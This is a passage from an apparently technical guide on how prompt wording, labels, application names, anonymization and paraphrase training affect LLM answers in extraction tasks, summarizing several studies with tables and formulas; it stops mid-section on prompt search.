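The position of the question may matter more in longer prompts. In guidance from the time of Claude 3, Anthropic reported that placing the question after the documents improved response quality by up to 30% in its tests, especially with several complex documents. Its current guide still recommends this order for inputs of 20,000 tokens or more, but without the figure. The 30% is the best case, not an average, so developers would have to measure the benefit on their own documents.

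A label in front of the text can have a far larger effect, even in recent models. In *Discourse-Role Labels as Presentation-Time Variables for Context Use in Large Language Models*, Zhu, Li and Liu (2026) added a statement of a wrong answer to the prompt for each of 500 multiple-choice questions. They changed only the label on the statement and counted how often the model gave that wrong answer.

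| Model | Accuracy without the statement | Wrong answer adopted, no label | "Instruction" | "Example" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 72.4% | 95.6% | 11.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 77.4% | 44.6% | 74.8% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% | 61.0% | 81.2% | 7.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 29.4% | 73.4% | 85.4% | 32.0% |

GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 80.2% of the time under the label "Reference" and 71.6% under "Evidence", which was about the same as with no label. DeepSeek's rate was 73.6% under "Note", close to its rate under "Instruction". Llama-3-8B's highest rate, 88.4%, came with the invented word "Zorple", which suggests that a label doesn't have to mean anything to increase adoption in a small model. All four models had their lowest rate under "Example".

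The label changed the options' probabilities before the models wrote anything. In Qwen2.5-7B, the wrong option's log-probability was on average 9.2 higher than the right one's under "Instruction" and 5.7 lower under "Example". The wrong option was therefore typically about 10,000 times as probable as the right one under "Instruction" and about 300 times less probable under "Example".

The effect of a label also depends on the rest of the prompt. When Zhu and colleagues put text labeled "Reference" inside text labeled "Example", GPT-5.5 adopted the wrong answer 28.2% of the time, compared with 82.6% for "Reference" alone in the same test. An instruction to answer from the reference above raised adoption under every label they report, but only to 26.8% for "Example", compared with 99.6% for "Reference".

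These differences are probably larger than in ordinary extraction, because the statement gave the answer outright and the model only had to copy it. The gaps were smaller when the wrong answer appeared in something more like a passage, and the model almost never adopted the wrong answer on arithmetic problems that it had to work out. Still, "Example" is a risky heading for a document from which the model should extract facts. It suits the finished case in the full Larkpace prompt, where another app's notice shows the format and none of that app's data belongs in the answer.

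## What does naming the application do to the answer?

Naming an app in a prompt can affect the answer in three ways. The name identifies the product in question, it can trigger recall of facts about that product from training, and it can bring in assumptions about similar products. The answer alone rarely shows which of these happened. For example, an answer that Strava collects location data may come from Strava's policy, recalled from training, or from an assumption that any running app logs where people run.

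The Larkpace example shows what to expect when only the name changes and the question is still which personal data the app collects.

| Name | Question alone | Question with the notice |
|---|---|---|
| Strava (famous) | The model can recall facts about the real app | The notice gives the answer, but recalled facts may slip in |
| Larkpace (unknown) | With nothing to recall, the model has to guess or admit that it doesn't know | The name only links the question to the notice |
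| Tempo (also a common word) | The model may pick the wrong meaning or the wrong product | The notice makes clear that Tempo is an app for runners |
| "The app" (no name) | The model can't tell which app the question is about | The question works if the prompt mentions only one app |

Even an unknown name can suggest what an app does. "Larkpace" contains "pace", which might lead a model to guess that the app is for runners and list location and heart rate. Leaving the name out risks ambiguity, because the full Larkpace prompt includes another app's notice as a finished example, and "the app" could refer to either one.

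### The closest test with apps

No published experiment appears to have varied only the application name in an extraction or question-answering task, so most of the evidence below is by analogy with other kinds of names or tasks.

The closest test comes from research on automated app testing, where software has to enter sensible text into each field. In *Large Language Models for Mobile GUI Text Input Generation*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2024) had language models write these inputs for 115 pages of Android apps. An input succeeded if it moved the app to its next page within three attempts. One sentence of the prompt gave the app's name, the page's name and the number of text fields. In the 2026 version of the study, which covers nine models, removing that sentence lowered the average success rate from 71.4% to 70.0%.

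The rate fell in eight of the nine models, so the sentence probably helps a little. But the largest drop, 3.5 points, is only four pages, and one model improved by 1.7 points. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the app's name from the effect of knowing that the page is a sign-up page, which may be more useful. The rest of the prompt already described each field and the labels around it, so the name could add little.

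App names also differ in how much they describe. *Fill in the Blank* (2022) introduced an earlier tool of this kind, built on GPT-3, whose prompts open with the app's name and page. Its examples include "a money wallet app". The example app in *Unblind Text Inputs* (2024) is called "Flight". Such names practically describe what the product does, so removing them removes part of the description.

A prompt can describe an application without naming it. One prompt in *Requirements Satisfiability with In-Context Learning* (2024) asks a model to summarize an app's description in one sentence and to call the product "The mobile app" instead of using its name. The summary can still convey, for example, that the app is for runners.

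### Names with more than one meaning

Sedova, Litschko and colleagues (2024), in *To Know or Not To Know?*, tested whether models choose the right meaning of an ambiguous name. They used 49 names that can refer to a company or something else, such as Apple, Amazon, Jaguar and Ford. All six models could describe both meanings when the prompt specified which one to describe. The researchers then asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as Apple's founding year or its colour. They counted an answer as correct if it was about the right thing, even if the fact was wrong.

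To test which meaning each model tended to choose, the prompt told it to group the names by what they had in common, without specifying what that was. The table shows how often the models chose the right meaning.

| Meaning the question required | Name only | Name with its type ("company Apple") |
|---|---|---|
| The preferred one | 85.4% | 99.0% |
| The other one | 74.5% | 85.1% |

Across both meanings, accuracy was 80.0% with the name alone. The paper reports 90.5% with the type added, although its figures for the individual models average 92.0%. By either figure, the one extra word prevented about half of the errors.

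The remaining errors mostly involved the less preferred meaning. For example, the model Mixtral replied that Boeing is a corporation when asked for the date of birth of "a person Boeing". Sedova and colleagues link these preferences to popularity, using views of Wikipedia pages as a stand-in for how often each meaning occurs in training data. Boeing the company is nearly 1.5 times as popular as its founder, and no model chose the founder when the prompt gave only the name. For Tesla and Disney, where the person is more popular, models tended to answer correctly about the person.

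Asking a model whether a name is ambiguous is not a reliable way to check. Every model could describe both meanings, but only Llama 3 recognized that all 49 names had more than one.

These results suggest writing "the running app Tempo" instead of "Tempo", at least when the prompt has no passage. A question about data collection already rules out the musical meaning, but not another company with the same name. The models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones did better, so current models may make fewer of these errors.

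Stating a product's type in the prompt doesn't help if two products of the same type share a name. *A First Look at GPT Apps* (2024) reports that searching OpenAI's store for customized versions of ChatGPT, using 10,000 top app names, turned up apps with identical names and similar descriptions. For these, the prompt would need something more specific, such as the developer's name or a link.

### Names that should make no difference

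In some tasks, a name has no bearing on the correct answer. If Alice takes a ball to the kitchen, the ball is in the kitchen, and changing her name to Eve doesn't move it. *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning* (Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues, 2023) tested whether changing such names affects the answers of two small models, Flan-T5-XL and GPT-J. Each prompt had five worked examples and a question. The researchers replaced the main person's name throughout with another first name, and tried sets of 200 names.

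These are Flan-T5-XL's test accuracies when both the examples and the question used the new name. The bAbI tasks are simple reasoning puzzles, CLUTRR is another reasoning test, and GSM8k contains school mathematics problems.

| Task | Original names | Best names | Worst name |
|---|---|---|---|
| bAbI 12 | 95.5% | 99.0% | 93.0% |
| bAbI 14 | 77.5% | 79.5% | 76.6% |
| bAbI 16 | 53.3% | 61.3% | 55.9% |
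| CLUTRR | 53.0% | 54.6% | 53.1% |
| GSM8k | 10.5% | 11.3% | 10.1% |

The 8-point gain on bAbI 16 overstates the effect of a good name. Even the worst name beat the original names by 2.6 points, so part of the gain probably came from using one name throughout the prompt. The "best names" column also scores the majority answer from prompts with ten different names, and a majority vote can raise accuracy by itself. On the questions used to select the names, where there was no vote, the best single name scored 61.7% and the worst 55.5%.

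That still leaves a difference of about 6 points between two names that should be interchangeable. The difference doesn't seem to be due to chance, because the gains were consistent across different sets of names and carried over to new questions. Goodarzi and colleagues checked whether the results could be explained by how common a name is, how many tokens it uses, or how improbable the resulting prompt is under the model (its perplexity). None of these explained them, and the best names differed from task to task.

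First names in puzzles differ greatly from app names in privacy notices, and both models are old. The study still shows why replacing Larkpace with a single other name would be a weak test. If the answer changed, the cause could be something the model had learned about the new name or an arbitrary effect like the ones above. An experimenter needs several invented names to distinguish the two.

In relation extraction, names can also suggest a relation that the sentence doesn't state, a problem known as entity bias. From "Steve Jobs criticized Apple", a model might extract that Jobs worked for Apple, which is true but not in the sentence. Replacing both names with unfamiliar ones exposes the error, because the new sentence supports the same relation as the old one. Similarly, in Zhou and colleagues' relation-extraction test, GPT-3.5 sometimes gave remembered answers that the passage contradicted.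 An app and a type of data form the same kind of pair, so a model could report that Strava collects contacts because it associates the two, even if the notice doesn't state this.

### Hiding the name

Researchers in finance often hide company names from language models to avoid look-ahead bias. A model that reads a 2020 report may already have learned in training what happened to the company in 2021. Hiding the name should force the model to rely on the text, but it can also remove information the model needs to interpret the text correctly.

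*Anonymization and Information Loss* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) measured how much useful information is lost when text is anonymized. GPT-4o-mini estimated the probability of a credit downgrade from transcripts of calls in which managers discuss their company's results. The researchers compared its estimates with actual downgrades over the next 12 months, using the original transcripts and two masked versions. In one version, a program replaced names, numbers and places with placeholders such as "FIRM_1". In the other, a language model masked these details and paraphrased the text.

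The original transcripts gave the best predictions. The calls and downgrades came after the model's training ended, so it couldn't have remembered the outcomes. When a statistical model included both the original and masked scores, the masked scores added no significant information.

To describe the loss, Wu and colleagues put both scores on a scale with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and write the masked score $A$ in terms of the original score $R$:

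$$A = \rho R + u$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between the original and masked scores, and $u$ is the part of the masked score that the original doesn't account for. If $u$ has no useful information, the masked score explains only $\rho^2$ times as much of the variation in outcomes as the original does. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 64% as much.

The size of $u$ for a single document, $|A - \rho R|$, is called the anonymization gap. If $\rho$ is 0.8 and a call scores 1.5 in the original and 0.3 when masked, the gap is 0.9. Masked scores predicted downgrades less well for calls with a large gap. Computing the gap doesn't require the correct answers, so it can help users find the new documents whose interpretation depends most on the hidden details.

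They also asked the model to rate ten risk factors in each call and to support every rating with an exact quote. In the version with placeholders, 59.4% of the loss came from cases where the model chose the same quote but rated its risk differently. The rest came from missing or different quotes. One of their examples shows why this can happen. A plan to lay off 10,000 employees may be a bad sign at a struggling retailer and a good sign at a profitable technology company, but masking turns both into the same sentence.

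Restoring the names of companies and executives recovered much of the lost accuracy, as did restoring the numbers, but neither recovered all of it. The company's name was never restored on its own, so its separate effect remains unknown. *Multidimensional Views Behind Target-Price Revisions* (2026) comes closer to isolating that effect. A model scores analysts' reports with the company's name and ticker symbol hidden, with the analysts' target share price hidden, with both hidden, and with neither hidden. Comparing these versions shows the effect of hiding the company's identity, both when the target price is visible and when it isn't.

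A model's knowledge about a company is useful for predicting downgrades, but it can cause errors in extraction, where the answer should depend on the document. The effect is probably smaller for plain facts, because a statement like "We store your email address" leaves much less room for interpretation than a plan for layoffs.

An experimenter can replace a name with another real name instead of a placeholder. *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) describes a method that exchanges names of the same category between texts, which distorts the meaning somewhat. The swapped text looks more natural than text with placeholders, but a famous new name can bring its own associations. Swapping is therefore useful for testing whether names matter, but less suitable for producing a neutral version.

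A model may also recognize a product whose name is hidden. Wu and colleagues cite work by Lopez-Lira and colleagues (2025) in which models could often identify masked texts from the surrounding details. A model could likewise recognize a famous app from an unusual feature described in its privacy notice.

### Using the name, and doing without it

An app's name can be enough for a language model with web search to find its privacy policy. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Conflect*, built a tool that warns people about an app's data practices while they use the app. They gave the model only each app's name, and it found the policy for 100.0%, 99.2% and 96.9% of the apps in three datasets. GPT-4o then extracted the passages about each type of data with average accuracies of 94.0%, 93.3% and 87.6%.

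In this arrangement the name is used only to find the document, and the facts come from the document rather than the model's memory. If the policy belongs to a different app with the same name, the model could extract every item correctly and still produce a list for the wrong product.

A model can also recall accurate facts from a name alone, without a search. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Big Step Forward?*, studied the iPhone report that lists the web domains each app contacts. They gave GPT-4o 165 domain names, many obscure to ordinary users, and asked what each one was. The model correctly identified 160 and indicated that it lacked information about the other five. This is strong evidence for domain names, but it may not apply as well to app names, because several apps can share a name, while a domain name belongs to one owner at a time and often contains the name of the company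 or service.

A model's assumptions about a type of product are a much poorer guide to what a document contains. In *Getting Inspiration for Feature Elicitation*, Wei, Xu and colleagues (2024) started from 20 app ideas, such as a travel planner or a parking space finder. GPT-4 broke each idea into smaller features, both by proposing them itself and by extracting them from app-store descriptions. The prompts described the idea but didn't name an app, so the proposals reflect general assumptions rather than facts about one product.

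| | Relevant features GPT-4 proposed | Relevant features from descriptions | Features in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas that existing apps already use | 29.3 | 21.6 | 7.4 |
| New ideas | 30 | 14.5 | 3 |

These figures are averages per idea. For ideas already in use, only about a quarter of the proposed features also appeared in the list from the descriptions. The others weren't necessarily wrong, since many features differed only in how broad or specific they were, and developers don't advertise basics such as removing an item from a shopping cart. For new ideas, GPT-4 also proposed some features that were not feasible, such as an algorithm for interpreting thoughts. When it extracted features from descriptions, it invented very little, and the researchers rated the results about 4.97 out of 5 for traceability to the text.

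Wang and colleagues avoided relying on such assumptions when they used GPT-4o to infer why an app had accessed a user's data. Their prompt template includes what the app does, what its privacy policy states about the data, and a record of the program functions that led to the request, but it has no place for the app's name. In a test with 42 apps, two experts judged 91% and 93% of the inferred purposes accurate.

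In one of the study's examples, a weather app requested the user's location twice. The function names suggested that one request was for updating the forecast and the other for advertising. A model going only by the type of app would probably have given the forecast as the reason both times. The study didn't test a version with the app's name added, so it shows that a model can do well without the name, but not whether the name would have helped.

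### When to include the name, and how to check

A name should help most when the prompt has no passage, the product is well known and the name is unambiguous. If the product is unknown, naming it without a passage mainly leads the model to guess. When there is a passage, the name helps the model tell several products apart, but it adds little if there is only one.

The name is most likely to mislead when the passage differs from what the model learned in training, as with a revised privacy notice. Recent models usually follow a passage that directly contradicts their training, so the greater risk may be that they fill in what the notice leaves out. The Larkpace notice doesn't mention photos, but Strava lets users post them, so after the name change a model might add photos to the list even if it reads every sentence correctly.

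Swapping names can test for this. The new name has to replace the old one everywhere, including in web and email addresses, while the rest of the prompt and the answer key stay the same. Different pairs of prompts then test for different effects:

| Prompts to compare | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| Several invented names, with the notice | Arbitrary effects of particular names |
| Strava and the invented names, with the notice | Recalled facts about Strava |
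| "Larkpace" and "the running app Larkpace", no notice | Assumptions about running apps |
| "Tempo" and "the running app Tempo", no notice | Confusion about what the name means |

The comparison with Strava works because every version of the notice describes the app as being for runners, so assumptions about running apps should affect all the answers about equally. Repeat runs are necessary here too. Suppose the extracted list changes for 4% of notices when the same prompt runs twice, 6% when one invented name replaces another, and 15% when a famous name replaces an invented one. Arbitrary effects and chance would then account for about 6 points, and the other 9 would probably come from the famous name itself. Comparing the added items with the famous app's real policy would show whether the model had recalled them.

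If the famous name changes the answers, a developer can replace it with "the app" in both the notice and the question, then have the software add the real name to the results. Neutral labels such as "App A" and "App B" would distinguish several notices in one prompt.

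## Why does wording change the answer, and what reduces the effect?

A model picks its answer by comparing probabilities, so a new wording changes the answer only if it shifts them far enough to put a different option on top. Suppose that the question is whether an app collects a certain kind of data, and the model has to answer yes or no. On the log-odds scale, 0 means that both answers are equally likely. The model's leaning towards yes for item $i$ under wording $j$ then splits into three parts:

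$$\ell_{ij} = e_i + b_j + r_{ij}$$

Here $e_i$ is the average leaning for item $i$ over all wordings, $b_j$ is the shift that wording $j$ causes in every item, and $r_{ij}$ is the shift specific to that wording and item. The model answers yes if $\ell_{ij}$ is above 0. A new wording that subtracts 1 leaves the answer at yes if $e_i$ is 3 (a 95% probability of yes), but changes it to no if $e_i$ is 0.5.

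Answers should therefore change most often when the model gives two options nearly equal probability. Kolbeinsson, Narsinghani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stability-Aware Prompt Optimization for Clinical Data Abstraction*, using the small medical model MedGemma 4B to judge whether patients' records supported a given instruction. When an answer stayed the same under three paraphrases, the two options' probabilities usually differed by close to 1, and the difference tended to be smaller when the answer changed. But the correlation between this difference and stability was only 0.20 (p = 0.056), so the model's confidence was a poor guide to which answers depended on the wording.

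GPT-3 rejected obvious conspiracy theories and stereotypes but made mistakes on common misconceptions, and its responses were inconsistent across prompts.

### Biases towards certain answers

The simplest cause is a shift that affects every item, the $b_j$ above. Zhao and colleagues (2021), whose work Sadrieh summarizes, identified three such biases in GPT-3. The model favoured labels that were frequent among the worked examples, labels that came near the end of the prompt, and labels made of common words. If the last example in a prompt is "not collected", the model becomes more likely to answer "not collected" for the next item, regardless of its content. Swapping two examples can change which label comes last. This may partly explain why Kohler and Daniel got different output from GPT-3 after such a swap, although their task had no fixed set of labels.

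Zhao and colleagues' remedy, contextual calibration, estimates the bias and divides it out:

1. Replace the item with an input that has no content, such as "N/A", and record the probability of each label.
2. Divide each label's probability for a real item by its probability for the empty input.
3. Rescale the results so that they add up to 1.

If $p_c$ is the probability of label $c$ for the real item and $\bar{p}_c$ its probability for the empty input, the calibrated probability is

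$$q_c = \frac{p_c/\bar{p}_c}{\sum_k p_k/\bar{p}_k}$$

Suppose the model gives "collected" a probability of 0.7 and "not collected" 0.3 when the input is empty, and 0.6 and 0.4 for a real item. Dividing each item probability by its empty-input probability gives 0.6/0.7 = 0.86 and 0.4/0.3 = 1.33, which rescale to 0.39 and 0.61. The answer changes to "not collected" because the item made "collected" less likely than it was with the empty input.

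Calibration can also make two wordings agree. Suppose a second wording has empty-input probabilities of 0.45 and 0.55, and the item provides the same evidence as before. The model then gives 0.34 and 0.66, which conflicts with its uncalibrated answer to the first wording. After calibration, the probabilities are 0.39 and 0.61 for both wordings.

Calibrating with an empty input can distort extraction, because the model's answer to that input may be correct rather than biased. If the question is whether a privacy notice mentions contacts and the notice reads "N/A", the correct answer is "no", and a good model might give it a probability of 0.9. If the model then gives "no" a probability of 0.7 for a real notice, calibration turns this into a 0.79 probability of "yes". Batch Calibration, a later method that Sadrieh also describes, avoids the artificial document by estimating the bias from the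 model's predictions on a batch of real, unlabelled inputs. However, it could wrongly correct for a label that really is common.

Calibration also needs a fixed list of labels and access to their probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It applies the same correction to every item, so it can remove $b_j$ but not $r_{ij}$, and $r_{ij}$ accounts for much of the sensitivity that Sadrieh measured.

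### Distances inside the model

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) look for the cause in the model's internal calculations. A model converts the prompt into a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, which each layer recalculates before the model predicts the next token. Liu and Chu treat all the calculations after a given layer as a mathematical function of the hidden state.

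Let $\mathbf{h}_0$ and $\mathbf{h}_1$ be the hidden states for two wordings of the same question, $\Delta\mathbf{h}$ the difference between them, and $\pi(y \mid \mathbf{h})$ the probability of the correct answer $y$. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates the change in a function from its slope at the starting point:

$$\log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_1) - \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0) \approx \nabla \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0)^{\top} \Delta\mathbf{h}$$

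The gradient $\nabla \log \pi$ lists how strongly the output responds to each number in the hidden state. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths, so

$$|\Delta \log \pi| \le \lVert \nabla \log \pi(y \mid \mathbf{h}_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert \Delta\mathbf{h} \rVert$$

holds as long as the Taylor approximation does. If paraphrases had almost identical hidden states, this upper bound would be close to 0 and the wording would hardly matter.

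Liu and Chu measured both factors in 11 models with up to 4 billion parameters, using 12 prompt templates. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between paraphrases grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still increased. In an image classifier, by contrast, pictures of the same class moved closer together over the first three of four stages. Liu and Chu conclude that language models spread apart prompts with the same meaning instead of clustering them, and that this makes the models sensitive to wording.

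The comparison between the two kinds of model is weaker than it looks. For the image classifier, every vector was rescaled to a length of 1, so no distance could exceed 2. A distance of 70 is possible only without that rescaling. If hidden states get longer from layer to layer, those of paraphrases will move apart even when their directions stay the same. A high upper bound also allows a large difference in the output but doesn't guarantee one. In addition, a first-order approximation is least reliable when the hidden states are far apart.

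Liu and Chu also ran a model on one wording, replaced its hidden state at a chosen layer with the hidden state from another wording, and let the calculation continue. In Qwen1.5-4B, the average gap between the correct answer's log-probabilities under the two wordings was 2.49 without the replacement. It fell to 1.66, 1.06 and 0.73 when they replaced the hidden state a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the model. A gap of 2.49 means the correct answer was about 12 times as probable under one wording as under the other, and a gap of 0.73 means it was about twice as probable.

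The experiment confirms that the effect of wording passes through the hidden states, as it must. They also regard it as proof that the distance causes the sensitivity, but it doesn't show that greater distance makes one model more sensitive than another. The replacement makes part of the first calculation identical to the second, so some reduction was almost inevitable.

The probability of the correct letter can also change without changing the answer. Several of the 12 templates end with the last answer option and never ask for a letter. A model might therefore write something else first, which makes all the letters less probable without changing their ranking. The log-probabilities of wrong options shifted by about as much as those of the correct one, which fits this explanation. The same explanation may also account for why the template usually affected the score of the next token more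 than the question did.

The study is more useful for showing which changes matter. Typing errors usually moved the hidden state furthest, followed by stray spaces, capitals and punctuation, and then by synonyms. In tests on much larger models, Romanou and colleagues also found that paraphrases were less harmful than typing and spacing errors. Changing the order of a template had a larger effect than inserting a few tokens. The study contradicts itself on whether replacing words matters more than moving them.

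If distance is the cause, training a model to give paraphrases similar hidden states should help. Sadrieh tested CoIN, which rewards a model when the hidden states for two wordings of one item are more similar than those for two different items. In two models with about a billion parameters or fewer, a version aimed at the end of the prompt raised the average difference between these similarities to 0.61, from 0.21 and 0.08 with the original version. But the answers varied as much between wordings as before, or slightly more, and the overall score fell by 0.4 points in one model and 4.4 in the other. This is evidence against Liu and Chu's explanation, although CoIN compares the directions of hidden states, while Liu and Chu measured the raw distances between them.

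### Combinations of words

Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, ask which words a model combines to reach its answer and whether those combinations survive a change of wording. They hide every possible subset of the words in a question and its answer options, and record the model's log-odds of the correct answer each time. If $v(S')$ is the result when only the words in $S'$ are visible, the joint effect of a set of words $S$ is

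$$I_S = \sum_{S' \subseteq S} (-1)^{|S|-|S'|}\, v(S')$$

The interaction between two words is the result with both visible, minus the results with each one alone, plus the result with neither. For the sentence "We do not read your contacts", let $v$ be the log-odds that the model answers "collected". Suppose $v$ is 0 with "not" and "contacts" both hidden, 2 with only "contacts" visible, 0 with only "not" visible, and −1 with both visible. The interaction is then −1 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −3, which means the model has used the negation.

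In one of the study's examples, the question was which of four animals does not lay eggs. Changing "Answers" to "ANSWERS" in the template made the model switch from the correct answer to a wrong one. The joint effect of "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the joint effect of "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

In the models examined this way, about half of the important interactions changed sign when the answer changed, and only 3% to 7% stayed similar. Most were also unstable when the answer stayed the same.

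Qin and colleagues scored 50 open models on the average relative change in these interactions between templates that differed only in details such as capital letters and separators. An interaction that doubles in size scores 0.67, and one that changes sign scores the maximum of 2. The most stable model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, still averaged 1.27, which is what an interaction would score if it shrank to less than a quarter of its size. Since models often give the same answer despite such changes, much of this instability must cancel out. The measure also gives weak interactions as much weight as strong ones, and a small absolute change in a weak one can produce a high score.

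Four things went with greater stability:

- further training on instructions or dialogue
- a larger number of parameters within the same series
- a dense design, which uses the whole model for every token, instead of a mixture of experts, which uses only selected parts
- worked examples in the prompt, with the largest drop usually coming from the first one

Stability improved most for combinations of few words. Combinations of more than two thirds of the words stayed about as unstable as before. If this also holds for extraction, rules with several conditions would be the most sensitive to changes in wording, even in large models.

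Adding one worked example is the only one of the four methods that a user can apply without changing the model. It isn't a safe default, because a single example lowered the accuracy of all five models in Dennstädt and colleagues' tests on mammography reports. Examples also introduce the label and order biases that Zhao and colleagues found in GPT-3.

### Do larger models depend less on wording?

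Figures from Cao and colleagues (2024), which Sadrieh reports, seem to contradict Qin and colleagues' result for model size. In the Llama 2 chat family, the standard deviation of the score across prompts rose from 0.133 in the 7-billion-parameter model to 0.156 in the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model's best and worst prompts were 45 points apart, and the worst scored 9.4%.

Qin and colleagues follow changes inside the model on single questions, while Cao and colleagues compare scores, and the two studies use different prompts. A model that does badly under every prompt has a small spread between its scores because they have little room to fall, so the spread can grow as a model improves.

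Both trends appear in Sadrieh's results. The following figures are for models trained on a random mix of paraphrases and tested on 11 unfamiliar datasets. The variance is calculated for each item's score across wordings, then averaged over the items that the model could solve under at least one wording. An item marked either right or wrong would have a variance of 0.25 if the model got it right under half of the wordings.

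| Model | Variance across wordings | Gap between best and worst template |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.114 | 31 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.031 | 22 points |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.124 | 20 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.033 | 28 points |

In both families, the variance for single items was more than 70% lower in the larger model. The gap between templates shrank in the Llama family but grew in the Qwen family, so a larger model can be steadier on single items and still do badly with a particular template. The Qwen result may be partly an artifact, since Sadrieh suspects that the larger model behaved unusually because its last layer was left untrained. Size also wasn't the only difference, because Sadrieh trained the small models in full but only added small sets of weights to the large ones.

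### Paraphrases that conflict in training

A common way to make a model robust to changes in wording is to train it on several wordings of each task. For every training example, the software calculates a gradient, which gives the direction and amount by which to change each weight in the model. Sadrieh compared the gradients for different wordings. In Llama 3.2 1B, at least two wordings produced gradients with opposite directions for 57% of the weights. Averaging the gradients, as ordinary training does, made the combined update about 20% smaller than the separate ones.

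The figure of 57% makes the conflict look larger than it is, because a weight counts even if only one wording's gradient has the opposite sign to the rest. With five unrelated gradients, 94% of weights would count. The gradients agreed fairly well, with an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The average of five equally long gradients with that similarity would be 20% shorter than each of them, which matches what Sadrieh observed. The conflict was strongest in the early layers, where the model is presumably still processing the surface form of the prompt.

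Sadrieh's remedy, Prompt-TIES, sets the smallest 20% of the values in each gradient to zero before merging the gradients. For each weight, it then finds the sign with the larger total and averages only the values with that sign. If five wordings produce changes of +4, +3, +2, −1 and −3 for a weight, the ordinary average is +1. Prompt-TIES gives +3, the average of the positive values, because they have the larger total. A variant called Prompt-DARE drops random values instead of the smallest ones.

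The table compares Prompt-TIES with training on a random mix of the same paraphrases. The score is Rouge-L (overlap with the reference answer).

| Model | Score, mixed → merged | Variance across wordings, mixed → merged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 52.2 → 50.0 | 0.114 → 0.067 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 54.8 → 54.1 | 0.124 → 0.056 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.8 → 64.3 | 0.031 → 0.026 |
| Qwen3 8B | 59.9 → 55.0 | 0.033 → 0.034 |

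Merging roughly halved the variance in the two small models and lowered accuracy by up to 2 points. On Qwen3 0.6B, the plain mix scored slightly higher than merging, although Sadrieh describes merging as the most accurate method. In the larger models, merging improved stability little or not at all, possibly because the small sets of added weights can't be merged one by one in the same way. Merging also requires storing a separate gradient for every wording, which multiplies the memory needed for gradients.

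The halving depends on the scoring method. When Sadrieh scored the same models by the answer option to which they assigned the highest probability, the variance fell only from 0.165 to 0.151 in Llama 3.2 1B and from 0.064 to 0.063 in Qwen3 0.6B. The gain may therefore come more from the form of the written answers than from which option the model chooses.

More consistent answers aren't necessarily correct. Sadrieh examined six items on which the 1B model had been especially erratic. After merging, the model gave the same answer under every wording for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong.

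Another method, PPCL, penalizes a model in training when its output probabilities differ between wordings. Of the methods compared, it gave the lowest variance on Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.022, but the highest on both Qwen models. In the Llama models, it made the probabilities agree across wordings on the kinds of task used in training, but much of this agreement disappeared on new kinds.

Training on more wordings was more dependable. In the two small models, average accuracy and the worst template's score generally rose with the number of training templates, and the variance fell, with diminishing returns. Looking for the single best template was much less useful, since the two models had the same best template in only about 30% of the datasets.

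### Training on varied prompts for table columns

*Robust LLM-based Column Type Annotation via Prompt Augmentation with LoRA Tuning* (Meng, Cao and Pottinger, 2025) is the clearest test of paraphrase training on extraction-like work. The model is given some values from a table column, such as London, Boston and Seattle, and picks the column's type from a list of 78 or 91 labels. An existing system labelled a column containing "on-schedule" as a status type under one wording of the prompt and as a date under another.

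Meng and colleagues trained three models on either one template or three, and tested them on wordings that included two from neither set. One of these was a clean paraphrase. The other was deliberately chatty and told the model to pick a class only if it wanted to. These are the F1 scores on one of the two datasets, after training on 2% of the available columns:

| Model | Templates in training | Familiar wording | Chatty wording | Clean paraphrase |
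|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAN-T5 Base | 1 | 0.602 | 0.359 | 0.547 |
| FLAN-T5 Base | 3 | 0.646 | 0.638 | 0.645 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 1 | 0.712 | 0.591 | 0.657 |
| FLAN-T5 XXL | 3 | 0.747 | 0.737 | 0.748 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 1 | 0.735 | 0.649 | 0.698 |
| FLAN-UL2 | 3 | 0.785 | 0.774 | 0.780 |

With three templates, no model's F1 varied by more than 3.3 points between the test wordings on either dataset. Accuracy on the familiar wording also rose.

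The comparison somewhat favours the varied training, because using three templates tripled the number of training prompts. Each template also sampled values from the column differently, so the models were trained on more of the data. Meng and colleagues therefore ran a second test with equal numbers of prompts, in which the three templates covered only a third of the columns. For FLAN-UL2, the largest difference between wordings was then 2.3 points, compared with nearly 4 for one template and all the columns. Varied training helps, but much less when both models have had plenty of training. The one-template models also did best on the wording they were trained on.

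Training on a single template can make a model sensitive to wording. Meng and colleagues retrained all the weights of Llama 3.1 8B on one wording, and its F1 averaged 58 points lower on two new wordings, a clean paraphrase and a chatty version, than on the familiar one. Training on three templates raised F1 on the clean paraphrase to about the level of the familiar wording. F1 on the chatty version rose by 33 points but probably remained more than 20 points below that level.

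Qin and colleagues found that tuned models were more stable than their untuned versions. General instruction tuning exposes a model to many ways of asking, but tuning it on thousands of copies of one prompt can teach it to depend on that prompt. An organisation that tunes a model for one kind of document should vary the prompt's wording from the start, even if it expects to use only one prompt.

### Searching for a stable prompt

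Developers who can't retrain a model can look for a prompt that holds up under rewording. Kolbeinsson and colleagues, who work for a company that runs a system for extracting data from medical records, automated this search. Their program scores a prompt $P$ with

$$J(P) = \lambda_{\text{perf}}\,F(P) - \lambda_{\text{stab}}\,R(P)$$

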